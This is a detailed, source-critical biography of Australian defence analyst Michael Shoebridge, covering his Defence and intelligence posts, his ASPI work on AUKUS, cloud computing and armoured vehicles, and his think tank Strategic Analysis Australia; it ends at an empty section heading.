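# Michael Shoebridge: defence official, ASPI program director and founder of Strategic Analysis Australia

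## Government career, 1996 to 2018

Michael Shoebridge is an Australian defence and national security analyst. He worked in government from the 1990s until 2018, mostly in Defence. He then directed a research program at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank that the Australian government set up in 2001, and in 2022 he founded a small think tank, Strategic Analysis Australia (SAA). He is a different person from David Shoebridge, the Greens senator. The two are easy to confuse because the senator attends hearings about Defence. The Parliament of Australia's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2023), for example, lists a "Senator Shoebridge" as attending a February 2023 budget hearing.

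Shoebridge held senior posts in two intelligence agencies within Defence, meaning the Department of Defence and the organisation it runs with the armed forces. Analysts at the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) write intelligence assessments for Defence and the government, and the agency's American partner is the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, and its partner is the US National Security Agency. From 2002 Shoebridge belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top management grades of the Australian public service, whose members typically head a branch and later a division of several branches.

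Most of the dates for his posts come from Shoebridge himself. The fullest list is a CV from October 2022, RAAFSCA's *Michael Shoebridge*, which he had only partly updated. It has his new think tank at the top, under the name "Strategic Insights Australia", but still lists his ASPI job as current. Two shorter biographies, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Michael Shoebridge* and the one in Strategic Analysis Australia's *About SAA*, agree with the CV on what he did, but this is weak confirmation because he presumably supplied the text for all three. Parliament's records independently confirm one post by name and title, and audit and Defence documents at least show that the projects and units existed at the times he gives.

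### Ministers' offices and London

Shoebridge earned degrees in law and economics at the University of Sydney and a graduate diploma in legal practice at the University of Technology, Sydney. On 1 April 1996 he became departmental liaison officer to Ian McLachlan, the defence minister. A liaison officer is a public servant whom a department lends to its minister's office to carry papers and questions between the two. Shoebridge's duties included preparing McLachlan for Question Time every day Parliament sat.

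He stayed two and a half years, then spent a year as Defence adviser to another minister, Bruce Scott, before Defence seconded him to the UK Ministry of Defence in London. The RAAFSCA CV lists the year with Scott as 1999, and the Strategic Analysis Australia biography lists the London secondment as 1999–2000. Two and a half years from April 1996 would have ended around October 1998, so he could have worked for Scott until late 1999 and then moved to London, consistent with both sources.

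### The Armidale patrol boats

His first Senior Executive Service job, in 2002 and 2003, was Director General Minor War Vessels in the Defence Materiel Organisation, which bought and maintained equipment for Defence. By his own account he led about 180 people in seven places. They ran the Navy's minor projects, delivered the last two Huon class minehunters and kept the hydrographic ships, which chart the sea floor, in service. They also ran the tender to replace the Navy's 15 Fremantle class patrol boats, which had entered service between 1980 and 1984 with a design life of 15 years. The Navy used these boats to patrol Australia's economic zone and intercept people trying to enter the country by sea.

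The tender was unusual because it left open both the makeup of the fleet and who would own it. The Royal Australian Navy (2006) described it as performance-based. Defence asked for 3,000 days of patrol boat availability, with the capacity to surge to 3,600, and let industry decide the number and size of the boats. In the first stage, which began in September 2001, bidders had to offer both an outright sale and a lease under which private owners would supply and maintain the vessels.

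Defence preferred to lease the boats. *The Armidale Class Patrol Boat Project* (2005), a report by the Australian National Audit Office, describes how that plan failed. Defence added $65 million to the purchase bids to account for the extra risk it would carry as owner. With that adjustment, the four best lease bids were about one per cent cheaper on average, but this meant little because the bidders' own costings were only accurate to between five and fifteen per cent. Accountants also classed the deal as a finance lease, because the government would have had the use of the boats for 15 years and carried most of the risk, so the full cost would have fallen in a single year's budget. In June 2002 the government told Defence to buy the boats.

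Nine companies or consortia had responded to the first stage. Three went on to the second, which took place during Shoebridge's time in the job: Tenix, Australian Defence Industries, and Defence Maritime Services with the shipbuilder Austal as its subcontractor. They bid in November 2002. Defence dropped Australian Defence Industries in June 2003 and the next month held parallel workshops with the remaining two, who then submitted revised offers. Tenix proposed 13 steel boats and Defence Maritime Services 12 aluminium ones, which would cost $33 million, or about three per cent, more over their whole life. Navy staff judged the aluminium boats' better performance worth the difference, and Defence named Defence Maritime Services its preferred tenderer in August 2003. They signed the contract in December, about when Shoebridge moved to his next job.

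In the CV he puts the Armidale boats at $365 million. The contract that Defence signed was worth $552.86 million before goods and services tax, and covered 15 years of support as well as construction. The Australian National Audit Office put the acquisition part at roughly three-fifths of the total, or about $332 million. Adding Australia's 10 per cent tax gives almost exactly $365 million, though that could be a coincidence because "three-fifths" is rounded. The CV figure is believable as a price for the boats alone, but it is wrong as the value of the contract.

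The auditors, who did their fieldwork in the second half of 2004, thought the contract was sound. Defence paid for construction in instalments tied to 108 milestones and could claim damages for late delivery. After delivery, it would pay a daily fee only for boats that were available and withhold money if defects piled up, so a builder that delivered unreliable boats would lose profit for years. The auditors' main complaint was that Defence had signed the contract before writing the document that set out how the Navy would test whether the boats could do their job. The Maritime Development Division, which was separate from Shoebridge's branch, was responsible for that document. The auditors also found that Defence had spent $13 million on a radar surveillance system without competition and without fully working out what it would cost to support. They could not judge the boats themselves because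 the first was still under construction. The Navy eventually received 14, according to the Royal Australian Navy's *Armidale Class Patrol Boats*, after the government ordered two more in 2004.

### Finance, Washington and DIO

At the end of 2003 Shoebridge moved to the Department of Finance, which had been involved in the argument over leasing, to head its new Capability Assessment Branch. The branch's job was to give Finance's own view of every major Defence equipment proposal before Cabinet decided on it. He ran the branch until January 2005, and it was his first experience of the work he later set up inside Defence.

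From February 2005 to June 2007 he was the senior defence policy official at the Australian embassy in Washington, dealing with the Pentagon and the State Department while Australian special forces returned to Afghanistan and the United States sent extra troops to Iraq. He then became a deputy director of DIO. The CV doesn't date that post, but it must fall between mid-2007 and 2009, because he led the production of the intelligence assessments for the 2009 Defence White Paper, the government's statement of defence strategy, force plans and funding. From 2009 to 2011 he headed the division of the Prime Minister's department that coordinated defence, intelligence and research matters, under Kevin Rudd and then Julia Gillard.

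### Strategic Policy: the export control law and the 2013 White Paper

Shoebridge dates his return to Defence, as head of Strategic Policy, to May 2011. In footnotes from a Senate inquiry, the Parliament of Australia cites evidence given on 2 March 2012 by "Mr Michael Shoebridge, First Assistant Secretary Strategic Policy, Department of Defence". He is not among the witnesses listed in the Parliament of Australia's *Official Committee Hansard* (2011) for the October 2011 budget hearing, but that list covers only officials who attended.

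The inquiry concerned the Defence Trade Controls Bill, which had two purposes. The first was to implement a treaty that Australia and the United States had signed in 2007. Until then, a company needed a separate American licence for each export of military equipment to Australia. Under the treaty, eligible goods could move without licences among members of an "Approved Community", as the minister Jason Clare explained in a speech printed by Australian Defence Magazine. The second purpose was to tighten Australia's own export controls. Anyone shipping a controlled item overseas already needed a permit. The bill extended this requirement to anyone who sent the know-how behind such items abroad electronically, for example by email or fax, and to brokers who arranged supplies between other parties. Pacific Sentinel (2012), a blog that reposted the ministers' announcement, lists technology for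 chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the things covered.

Universities saw, as Defence had not, that the bill's criminal offences could apply to researchers, who email technical material to foreign colleagues all the time. In the chapter *Failure to consult with university and research sectors*, the Australian Parliament's committee concluded that Defence began serious consultation with universities only in March 2012, four months after the bill had entered Parliament, and only because the committee had asked for it. Defence had told Parliament that the effect on universities would be small, while admitting that it had no data. It said it had written to Universities Australia, the sector's peak body, on 9 May 2011 and received no reply. Michael Biercuk, a Sydney physicist, told the hearing of 21 March that Defence had begun discussing such matters with his side about an hour earlier.

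Shoebridge's own recorded evidence concerned the United States' reform of its arms export rules, which was under way at the same time. Some senators wondered whether Australia should wait for the result. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of the Inquiry* quotes him describing the reform as "streamlining the US approaches and creating simpler lists for people". The committee was not reassured and thought it would be folly to go ahead while important matters remained unresolved.

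By mid-2012 the argument had narrowed to two sets of amendments. The universities wanted option 3, which would aim enforcement at a small class of high-risk work and exempt basic and applied research. Defence wanted option 4, which exempted transfers inside Australia but otherwise treated an email sent abroad much like a physical shipment. Defence's reasons were that Australia had obligations under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, and that companies would not have to run separate compliance systems for goods and knowledge. In July Defence also announced that it would seek permit requirements for some academic publications, although it had earlier told universities that it did not intend to control publication. Talks broke down in August.

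The defence minister, Stephen Smith, then appointed Ken Peacock and the Chief Defence Scientist, Alex Zelinsky, to consult again, and Australia's Chief Scientist, Ian Chubb, chaired two roundtables in September. The compromise, which the committee set out in the Parliament of Australia's *Consultations and proposed amendments*, exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. It also included a pilot study, a steering group and a transition period of at least two years. The University of Sydney said its key concerns were "largely unchanged" and feared that Australian researchers would face tighter rules than American researchers. Greens and Liberal senators dissented from the committee's final report, the Parliament of Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Bill 2011 [Provisions]* (2012). Parliament passed the bill on 31 October 2012.

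In his CV, Shoebridge takes credit for "negotiating and delivering the new risk-based approach for defence exports" but does not mention the dispute over it. He deserves some of the credit, because the law passed and he ran the division responsible for it. He also deserves some of the blame for the consultation, although the first letter to Universities Australia went out in the month he arrived. He also writes that he brought the American treaty into force in 2012. That is the right year for the legislation, but the treaty took effect in May 2013.

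The White Paper overlapped with all this. Smith and the prime minister commissioned it in May 2012, a week before a budget that cut $5.454 billion from Defence over the forward budget period, and asked for it in the first half of 2013. Defence had assembled dedicated teams to write earlier White Papers. Shoebridge points out that the 2013 paper is the only one that Strategic Policy Division wrote itself, alongside its ordinary work. It appeared in May 2013. It described Australia's region as the "Indo-Pacific" and set a target of two per cent of GDP for the defence budget, but gave no date for reaching it.

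The strategy was written during a round of budget cuts, and funding was its obvious weak point. Outside specialists reviewed the paper chapter by chapter in *The 2013 Defence White Paper* (2013), a special issue of the Australian journal *Security Challenges*. Stephan Frühling called his article "Strategic Guidance without Strategy". Peter Jennings, who had been Defence's deputy secretary for strategy in late 2011, also contributed.

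### ASD and the Contestability Division

In mid-2014 Shoebridge moved to ASD as deputy director for intelligence. He was one of four deputies, according to his Australian Army Research Centre biography. He led the production of intelligence for ministers, senior officials and military operations, and dealt with foreign partner agencies. Little else about the job is public. Years later he questioned in print how ready the agency was for artificial intelligence.

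His last government post, from February 2016 to February 2018, was head of the new Contestability Division in Defence. "Contestability" is the department's word for arm's-length checking of proposals to buy equipment before ministers decide on them. The division resulted from the First Principles Review, a study of how Defence was organised that the government released on 1 April 2015.

Before the review, the Capability Development Group, under a military head, both developed equipment proposals and costed them. *First Principles Review* (2015), an analyst's article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, set out the case against this arrangement on the day of the review's release. It argued that the Army, Navy and Air Force know what they need, but each has reasons to aim high. A service that asks for the most advanced ship or aircraft does not itself bear the consequences if delivery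 is late or another service has to go without equipment. The result had been a list of planned purchases that Defence could not afford. The reviewers accepted this argument and recommended abolishing the group, leaving the services and the vice chief of the defence force to define requirements, and having a civilian deputy secretary challenge those requirements.

An earlier Defence division, Force Development and Analysis, had challenged the services' proposals for years. By the late 1990s, relations were so bad that people in the department nicknamed it the Forces of Darkness and Anarchy. The analyst, who favoured separate checking, thought some of the hostility was healthy and some was the division's own fault, because it had at times argued for the sake of arguing and given too little weight to professional military opinion. Shoebridge's task was to rebuild the function without renewing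 the conflict with the services.

Under the new system, the service that wants the equipment sets out what it needs, and the proposal enters Defence's investment program through a point called Gate Zero. A project team then writes the business case. During drafting, the division's staff test the documents on four counts that Sargeant (2017), a senior Defence official, listed in a progress report to the Senate: fit with the government's strategy, scope, technical feasibility and whether the cost is believable. When the proposal is ready, the division gives its own assessment to the Investment Committee, the senior group inside Defence that considers major purchases. Large projects then go to ministers, with Finance and the Prime Minister's department scrutinising Defence's work. The division cannot block a proposal, but the vice chief can if the project has not shown that it will work with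 the rest of the force.

So the division is independent of the people who want the equipment, but not of Defence. Some time after Shoebridge left, the department told a Senate hearing that the division had 39 staff in a Maritime Analysis Branch, 30 in an Air and Land Combat Branch and 33 in a Joint and Enabler Branch, Australian Defence Magazine reported. All 102 were Defence employees or members of the armed forces. Senators also asked what the division had advised about Naval Group, the French company then designing Australia's next submarines. Defence replied that the advice was "commercially sensitive and classified". The division's advice on risk in every other major purchase is also secret, so it is very hard for an outsider to test Shoebridge's own assessment that the division "has credibility and influence" with Defence's leaders. He has since become a public critic of the department's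 bureaucracy. The division still existed in September 2026, when Defence was advertising for a new head in a notice titled *Senior Executive Service Band 2*, carried by the National Indigenous Times.

The $270 billion figure in his later biographies is misleading. On the Strategic Analysis Australia site, he describes the division as analysing "the overall $270 billion investment program", and the Lowy Institute's *Michael Shoebridge* repeats the phrase. He oversaw the program attached to the 2016 Defence White Paper, which the earlier Australian Army Research Centre biography correctly puts at $200 billion. The higher figure comes from the government's defence plan of July 2020, more than two years after he left for ASPI.

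## Director at ASPI, 2018 to 2022

Shoebridge joined ASPI in February 2018, the month he left the Contestability Division. This allowed him to criticise Defence's plans in public, after two years of doing so in secret. His biography on the Australian Army Research Centre site gives his first title as director of the "Defence & Strategy" program. By 2021 the program had become "Defence, Strategy and National Security", according to a biography published that year by ICDS, an Estonian think tank.

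### The institute and the job

ASPI (2024) describes itself as independent and non-partisan. John Howard's government created it to scrutinise defence policy and the officials behind it. Hamish McDonald (2022) writes in *Diplomacy on the defensive* that, in the months before the Iraq war, government figures were attacking ASPI's first director, Hugh White, because he and his analysts had disputed the case for invading. Howard, who was in the room, told them that White was doing exactly his job.

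Most of ASPI's money comes from the government it is supposed to scrutinise. McDonald puts the annual budget at $11 million, of which Defence paid nearly 40 per cent and other federal departments and agencies another 25 per cent. Foreign government agencies gave nearly $2 million in 2020–21, or 18 per cent. Arms manufacturers, including BAE, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, gave $316,000, or 3 per cent. The budget paid for about thirty analysts and twenty support staff.

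Each program director at ASPI leads part of the research under an executive director, who was Peter Jennings for most of Shoebridge's time there. Shoebridge led the work on defence and strategy, the institute's traditional subjects. Fergus Hanson ran the International Cyber Policy Centre, which by 2022 employed more analysts than Shoebridge's program. Shoebridge also wrote a good deal, often publishing a report together with a short article in The Strategist that gave its main argument.

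### Cloud computing and intelligence

His first big theme was the computers that security agencies use. With cloud computing, an organisation draws processing power on demand from a large shared pool instead of running its own servers. In The Strategist's *Why Australia's national security agencies need the cloud* (2019), Shoebridge argued that agencies would soon have little choice but to use the cloud, because software companies were increasingly writing their programs for it. An agency that kept its own servers, he warned, would end up paying for special Australian software to run on obsolete systems, while its American partners and its adversaries used something better. He compared this to the agencies' experience with mobile phones. Security officials first kept phones out, then banned only those with cameras, and gave up the ban when phones without cameras became hard to buy.

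He developed the argument with John Coyne and Albert Zhang in ASPI's *National security agencies and the cloud*, released on 27 May 2020. They identified four obstacles, which Shoebridge had already listed in 2019:

- No agency had planned or budgeted for the move.
- Agencies were used to working independently, but the cloud would work best as a joint project.
- Australia was short of people with the right skills.
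- Few providers could do the work, and agencies would have to decide how far to trust them, especially with data that a foreign government might demand from a foreign company.

*Cloud computing transformation must be led by ministers and agency heads*, the Strategist article that launched the report, states the main recommendation in its title. The reasoning was that heads of IT are too busy keeping existing systems running to push through a change of this size. The intelligence agencies would go first, with a large joint investment, and Defence would follow. According to Government News' *National security agencies lag on ICT*, the report also called for a central body of expertise to accredit providers and a revision of the government's cloud strategy, which left each agency to assess risks for itself. The authors estimated that American agencies were at least five years ahead.

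Two speakers from Oracle joined Coyne and Shoebridge at ASPI's event on the report. Oracle sells cloud services, so it had an obvious interest in the report's argument, though that does not make the argument wrong.

In *Collaborative and agile* (2021), Shoebridge, Coyne and Rajiv Shah, who ran a company called MDR Security, asked what Australia's intelligence agencies could learn from their British and American partners. They drew on their own experience in agencies and on the views of officials and analysts in both countries. They meant the report as a "guide-and goad-to actions" rather than an academic study, and readers have to take much of its evidence on trust.

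Their main finding was that agencies cooperate better when they share an urgent task than when someone reorganises them from above. For Australia that task was China, which they called the main test of the agencies' performance for the next five to ten years in *Strengthening intelligence collaboration*, a summary of the report on Open Forum. They wanted a smaller group to work together most closely on China: ASD, DIO, the Australian Secret Intelligence Service and the assessment staff of the Office of National Intelligence, with the domestic security service, ASIO, handling foreign interference and counter-espionage. This went against a 2017 review that had treated a much wider set of agencies as one community.

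Some of the paper's lessons were more practical. British agencies had built useful software on unclassified systems during the pandemic, and saved money by agreeing on design principles and reusing components, though each still needed some tools of its own. The paper also called for analysts to combine secret material with the huge amount of openly available data, but acknowledged that the Americans had found this slow and difficult.

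### Trade and the pandemic

Covid-19 led Shoebridge to write about subjects further from Defence. The Analysis & Policy Observatory, an online library of policy research, lists him as an author of *Returning to work during the pandemic*, which proposed mass testing and government funding for companies that could do rapid tests and analyse the results. *New beginnings*, published between the cloud and intelligence reports, reconsidered Australia's trading position in light of the pandemic, natural disasters and trading partners that used commerce to apply pressure. China applied such pressure to Australia from 2020, in retaliation that McDonald says affected $20 billion of trade.

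### AUKUS

On 15 September 2021 the leaders of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, an agreement on nuclear-powered submarines and advanced military technology. It ended Australia's $90 billion contract for French diesel-electric submarines. Shoebridge gave his explanation of the agreement in *Why Did AUKUS Happen?*, published by ICDS on 24 November 2021, and in an ASPI paper the following month.

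He thought "a single factor" had changed since Australia chose the French design in 2016, which was how aggressively China was behaving under Xi Jinping. In 2016 Australian leaders had not thought the region dangerous enough to justify nuclear submarines, and the Americans and British, who had shared the technology with nobody else since their own agreement of 1958, would probably have refused to provide it. This explains the Australian decision well but is too simple for all three governments, as his own article gives the other two further motives. Joe Biden wanted to show that leaving Afghanistan had freed the United States to concentrate on Asia, and Britain was looking for a role after Brexit.

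Shoebridge spends much of the article distinguishing AUKUS from Australia's other security and diplomatic ties. It does not oblige its members to defend one another, and Australia already had a treaty with the United States for that. He also did not see it as replacing the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), Australia's diplomacy in Southeast Asia, or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, whose technical work is too secret to spread easily to the armed forces.

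His most important claim was that AUKUS was about more than submarines. Australian naval officials hoped to have one nuclear submarine before 2040, and even eight would not by themselves change the military balance with China. So he described AUKUS as a "technology accelerator" running at two speeds. Artificial intelligence, cyber and quantum technologies and other undersea equipment were supposed to strengthen the three countries' forces during the 2020s and 2030s, with the submarines adding to this later.

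Much therefore depended on the faster half of the plan, but Shoebridge did not trust the existing defence organisations and their usual suppliers to deliver it. If they had already been doing that, he wrote, nobody would have needed AUKUS. In ASPI's *What is AUKUS and what is it not?* he proposed that each country give one person the authority to remove obstacles, and suggested a simple performance measure for the first three years. Australia's appointee might have to be a "supremo" from outside Defence who reported directly to the prime minister, according to a summary on The Runway, an Air Force website. He later came to doubt the submarine plan as well.

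### The infantry fighting vehicles

His sharpest dispute was with the Army, which wanted to buy up to 450 infantry fighting vehicles, which carry soldiers into battle under armour and then fight alongside them. They would come from either a Korean or a German company and replace 60-year-old armoured carriers. ANZDD's *Army fights to keep LAND 400 Phase 3 project amid doubts, confusion* (2022) called the purchase the most expensive in the Army's history, at $18 billion to $27 billion.

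Shoebridge attacked the plan in March 2022 in *Now is not the time to buy lots of heavy armoured vehicles*, an article in The Strategist. He pointed to the losses of Armenian, Russian and Israeli armour and asked why Australia expected to do better. Supporters of the purchase said the new vehicles would carry systems to protect them against drones and other weapons. Shoebridge replied that analysts had said the same about the Russians. This was a fair challenge, though the war in Ukraine was only weeks old and bad tactics may have caused many of the Russian losses.

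Brigadier Ian Langford answered the Army's critics at a conference in June, saying the vehicles were as essential to the combined force as the Air Force's F-35 fighters and the Navy's future frigates, Australian Defence Magazine reported.

In August the new Labor government asked Stephen Smith and Angus Houston to review Defence's strategy and plans by March 2023. Smith had been defence minister when Shoebridge worked on the 2013 White Paper, and Houston was a former chief of the armed forces. Shoebridge responded within two weeks with ASPI's *Marles' Defence Strategic Review*, named after the defence minister, Richard Marles, and a Strategist article summarising it. Defence could not afford its existing plans, he wrote, even with the budget increases Labor had promised. The armoured vehicles were the only very large project the government had not yet approved, and so the only one that could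 yield big savings.

He wanted the review to produce urgent decisions in four areas. The armed forces had to prepare for disasters caused by climate change, and for a Chinese presence close to Australia after Beijing's security pact with Solomon Islands. They needed to gain strength faster, since taxpayers would not pay more for the same slow methods. They should also stop delaying equipment in the hope of connecting every sensor to every weapon. Shoebridge, who was a senior official around 2010, warned Smith and Houston against relying on what they had learned in those years, when Defence drew up many of the plans it was still following.

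On 2 September an opponent replied to Shoebridge in The Strategist's *Land 400 Phase 3* (2022). Shoebridge had written that Australia could not deploy and support more than 700 heavy armoured vehicles in its region. The opponent pointed out that this was roughly the whole planned inventory of 450 infantry fighting vehicles, 211 reconnaissance vehicles and 75 tanks. Many of them would always be at home for training or in reserve, and no army sends everything it owns overseas. The opponent also denied that the Army was preparing for a long war against a power like Russia, saying it wanted armour to protect its soldiers in Australia's region, where it might face anything from a civil war to an invasion of a neighbour. Shoebridge had also proposed training and equipping part of the armed forces for disaster relief, which the opponent said would in practice fall to the Army and reduce its ability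 to fight.

The opponent was right about the 700 vehicles but made a much weaker case on cost. The opponent complained that Shoebridge had not explained why the project was unaffordable, and found it hard to believe that Defence would take a project to Cabinet without proper internal checks. Shoebridge had run those checks until 2018, and earlier checks had let through more than Defence could afford.

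In April 2023, after Shoebridge had left ASPI, the reviewers recommended cutting the order from 450 vehicles to 129, enough for one mechanised battalion (The New Daily, 2023). They also wanted landing craft and long-range missiles sooner. Shoebridge had argued for something similar, but he was hardly alone. ANZDD had reported in August 2022 that senior military and industry figures already expected the review to look for savings in the Army's projects.

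### ASPI's critics

By then ASPI had a reputation for being hawkish on China. White told McDonald that the founders had intended it to have no institutional view, but that it had acquired a single hard line. He said it only ever criticised government policy on China for not going far enough. Allan Behm, another former defence official, thought ASPI exaggerated China's ambitions and so encouraged governments to spend on weapons and neglect diplomacy. A retired security figure suspected ASPI had an interest in pleasing the companies that funded it.

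John Blaxland, a professor at the Australian National University, disagreed about the money and said ASPI's analysts had at times criticised their donors. He also thought its view of China was close to that of officials and prime ministers who had seen the secret evidence of Chinese interference. He would have preferred quieter language but believed ASPI had started a necessary debate and that the government should fund more think tanks, including ones that disagreed with it.

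In their complaints about China, the critics name Jennings rather than Shoebridge. McDonald recalls, for example, that Jennings quickly blamed China when the 2016 online census failed, but the cause turned out to be an overloaded system. Much of Shoebridge's work still fits White's description. He treated China as the reason for AUKUS and the main task of the intelligence agencies, and he wanted the government to move faster on both.

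The vehicle dispute fits it less well. Shoebridge wanted Defence to buy fewer vehicles, and The Strategist published an attack on him while he was still an ASPI director. ASPI then published a longer report on the vehicles by Albert Palazzo, which Marcus Hellyer (2022), in *What Role does Armour Play in the Direct Defence of Australia?*, called "excellent, balanced". So people at ASPI did disagree about equipment. Even the institute's harsher critics thought it still covered that subject well, and White's objection was about China.

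### The change of director

Jennings told ASPI's council in September 2021 that he would not seek another extension, according to InnovationAus' *Marise Payne's CoS tipped for top ASPI role*. On 29 March 2022 Peter Dutton, then defence minister, named Justin Bassi to succeed Jennings. Bassi had been chief of staff to the foreign minister, Marise Payne, and before that national security adviser to Malcolm Turnbull. Dutton cited Bassi's experience and wide networks in the Minister for Defence's *Appointment of a new Executive Director of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute* (2022).

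That August, Tom Ravlic (2022), in *Jobs for the boys accusations hit federal Liberal Party*, described documents, obtained by The Guardian under freedom of information law, showing that ASPI's council had preferred someone other than Bassi. According to passages quoted in HR Career's *Dutton's pick uncovered*, the council had also found Bassi suitable. Those passages refer to its first choice only as a "candidate". In September, McDonald wrote that a search panel including Brendan Nelson, a former Liberal defence minister, and Gai Brodtmann, a former Labor MP, had proposed Shoebridge, and that Dutton had vetoed him. The documents support McDonald's account of the veto, but only McDonald names Shoebridge.

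McDonald's article of 7 September also reported that Shoebridge had resigned, despite a promotion to deputy director, and had sent colleagues a "barbed email". It included this in an account of how Bassi's appointment had unsettled the institute, but did not give Shoebridge's reasons. He left that month. By the following April, Bec Shrimpton held his old post as program director, as ASPI's podcast on the Defence Strategic Review shows.

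## Strategic Analysis Australia, from 2022

When Shoebridge left ASPI in September 2022, he went straight to running his own think tank, at first called Strategic Insights Australia. Sources differ on when it began. *Peter Jennings*, a profile from the speakers' agency Saxton, dates SAA to mid-2023, and the copyright line on SAA's website gives the company name Strategic Analysis Australia Limited and the year 2023. But the site also carries Jennings's article *Chaotic start to 2023 for our China strategy*, dated 7 January 2023, though SAA could have added it later under its original date. The simplest explanation is that Shoebridge started alone in late 2022 and that the company and the present name followed in 2023.

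That would also explain why SAA calls Shoebridge its founder while the Lowy Institute calls him "a founder". The other founder was presumably Peter Jennings, his former boss at ASPI. After leaving ASPI, Jennings told The Canberra Times that he planned to write columns and a book and do some work at the Australian Defence Force Academy. By June 2023 he was writing regularly for SAA's site, and Australian Scholarly Publishing's page for the 2025 book *No Higher Priority* lists him and Shoebridge as SAA's directors. His present role is unclear, as SAA's undated team page does not list him.

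Marcus Hellyer, the head of research, also came from ASPI, where he wrote seven editions of its annual guide to the defence budget, *The Cost of Defence*. Before that he spent 12 years in Defence, mostly checking the cost and feasibility of equipment proposals, work that Shoebridge's Contestability Division later took over. He has a doctorate in history and once taught at Brandeis University. The team page lists one senior fellow, Lesley Seebeck, a former chief information officer of the Bureau of Meteorology who set up the Australian National University's Cyber Institute.

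Shoebridge produces much of Strategic Analysis Australia's output. In November 2026 its home page, *Featured Articles*, listed 20 articles and podcast episodes going back to March, and he was the author or co-author of 16.

### Money and independence

SAA aims to inform public debate and "government and corporate users". It describes its work as non-partisan and policy relevant, and says its analysts "can and do disagree". Opinions on the site belong to their authors, not to SAA.

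The analysts also take on commissioned research for private customers, and Strategic Analysis Australia (SAA) invites companies on its home page to discuss sponsorship. It says that it "is not a lobbying agency", but calls defence companies "key, positive stakeholders". SAA names no client or sponsor on either page, so a reader cannot tell whether an article touches on the interests of someone who pays it. ASPI's funding raised similar questions, but McDonald could report who funded ASPI and how much they gave.

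SAA discloses one industry link, Hellyer's role as director of strategy at C2 Robotics, an Australian company that develops autonomous military systems. This matters because SAA has consistently urged Defence to buy more such systems from Australian firms.

### The Grumpy Strategists

Shoebridge and Hellyer started a podcast, The Grumpy Strategists, on 1 September 2023. In the first episode, *The Defence Strategic Review health check* (2023), they discussed what had become of the review Smith and Houston delivered that year, and said that budget fights inside Defence were holding up investment decisions. By September 2026 they had reached episode 82, and in October they made their first video edition.

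The tone is jokey. Shoebridge and Hellyer claim to broadcast from a bunker, and in one 2026 episode Hellyer raids the bins of government offices to feed its furnaces. They often cover dry subjects that get little attention elsewhere. In March 2026, according to the episode notes on Strategic Analysis Australia's *The Grumpy Strategists*, they spent part of a 70-minute episode on the end of the Major Projects Report, a public account of how Defence's largest purchases were going. A parliamentary committee had let the report lapse, and a new committee was to hear from Defence in secret. Shoebridge and Hellyer doubted that talking to a few friendly politicians in private would make Defence perform better.

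A second strand, the Makers' Series, consists of interviews with people in Australian industry. Shoebridge and Loveard's *Grumpy Strategists* (2024) records that the first guest, on 29 February 2024, was Tom Loveard, chief technology officer and a founder of C2 Robotics. Hellyer, one of the hosts, now holds a post at the company, but SAA's team page gives no start date, so he may not have been Loveard's colleague at the time of the interview.

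### The series with the Institute of Public Affairs

SAA's largest project so far has been a plan for whichever party won the 2025 federal election. It wrote the plan with the Institute of Public Affairs (IPA), a free-market think tank, which published it as six papers between August 2024 and early 2025 and then as a book. Jennings, Shoebridge and Hellyer were the main authors. Jennings was also an adjunct fellow of the IPA, according to its page for the first paper, *The Defence of Australia*, which he wrote with Hargreaves.

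Each paper made six recommendations, which the authors thought a government could carry out, or at least start, within one three-year term. They believed the risk of war in Asia was rising sharply in the second half of the 2020s, while Defence was designing a force for the later 2030s and weakening the present one to pay for it.

Most of the recommendations in the first paper, Jennings, Shoebridge and Hellyer's *The Defence of Australia* (2024), involved allies. It said Australia should try to buy the American B-21 stealth bomber, and offer to host American ones, in case the AUKUS submarines came late. It also recommended letting the United States expand its rotating force of Marines in northern Australia to about 16,000 and inviting Japanese forces to join the rotations permanently. The second paper said Australia's own forces had too few ships, aircraft and vehicles, all too expensive to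 replace. Policy Commons lists sections on adopting autonomous systems quickly "even if they are not perfect" and on using more part-time personnel.

The third paper, on how Defence buys things, is the closest to Shoebridge's own career. In *Right Here Right Now*, Shoebridge, Jennings and Hellyer (2024) pointed out that Defence is the only Australian customer for major weapons and that a handful of large, mostly foreign companies are the only suppliers. This suits both sides in peacetime, because the companies can develop complicated equipment slowly and Defence gets the ships and aircraft it is used to. In a war, however, the armed forces would run out of missiles and parts within weeks, and the overseas factories that make them would supply their own governments first. *Right Here Right Now* calculated that Australia would spend $765 billion over ten years and still have a weaker military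 than today's until close to 2040.

Their remedy was to spend part of the budget on what they called "the small, the smart and the many", meaning large numbers of drones and cheap precise weapons from smaller firms. They wanted short contracts, bigger stockpiles, a fund of $1 billion a year that bypassed Defence's normal purchasing process, and at least one Australian-made armed drone in service within a term. They also wanted Australia to develop weapons with Ukraine, which could test them in combat.

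C2 Robotics is the kind of company that would gain from such a policy, which is a reason to read the paper carefully, but the argument does not depend on Hellyer's position. Shoebridge had doubted the usual suppliers in his writing on AUKUS in 2021, and the war in Ukraine had since given him much better evidence. The Institute of Public Affairs (IPA) says on the page for the sixth paper, its *No Time To Waste*, that individual supporters provide all its funding. In its notice of the book, SAA thanks the IPA for its partnership but does not mention money.

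The fifth paper covered weaknesses in bases and energy supply. The sixth returned to the north and the American alliance. It called for Australia to end a Chinese company's lease of the Port of Darwin, buy two more squadrons of F-35 fighters and negotiate a permanent military presence in Papua New Guinea. It also proposed cutting the number of senior officers and officials and moving the Defence Force Academy out of Canberra.

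The book, *No Higher Priority*, collects all 36 recommendations in 248 pages. Defence Connect's *3% by 2028* reported that General Sir Peter Cosgrove, a former chief of the armed forces, launched it in Sydney. SAA announced the book on 11 March 2025, shortly after Chinese warships had held live-fire exercises in the Tasman Sea. In the notice, also titled *No Higher Priority* (2025), Jennings, Hellyer and Shoebridge thanked the warships and the Trump administration for showing how urgent the matter was. Military Books Australia's *No Higher Priority* (2025) put "helpful" in inverted commas when describing the recommendations, and said that neither they nor the tone would surprise anyone who knew the IPA.

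### Three per cent of GDP

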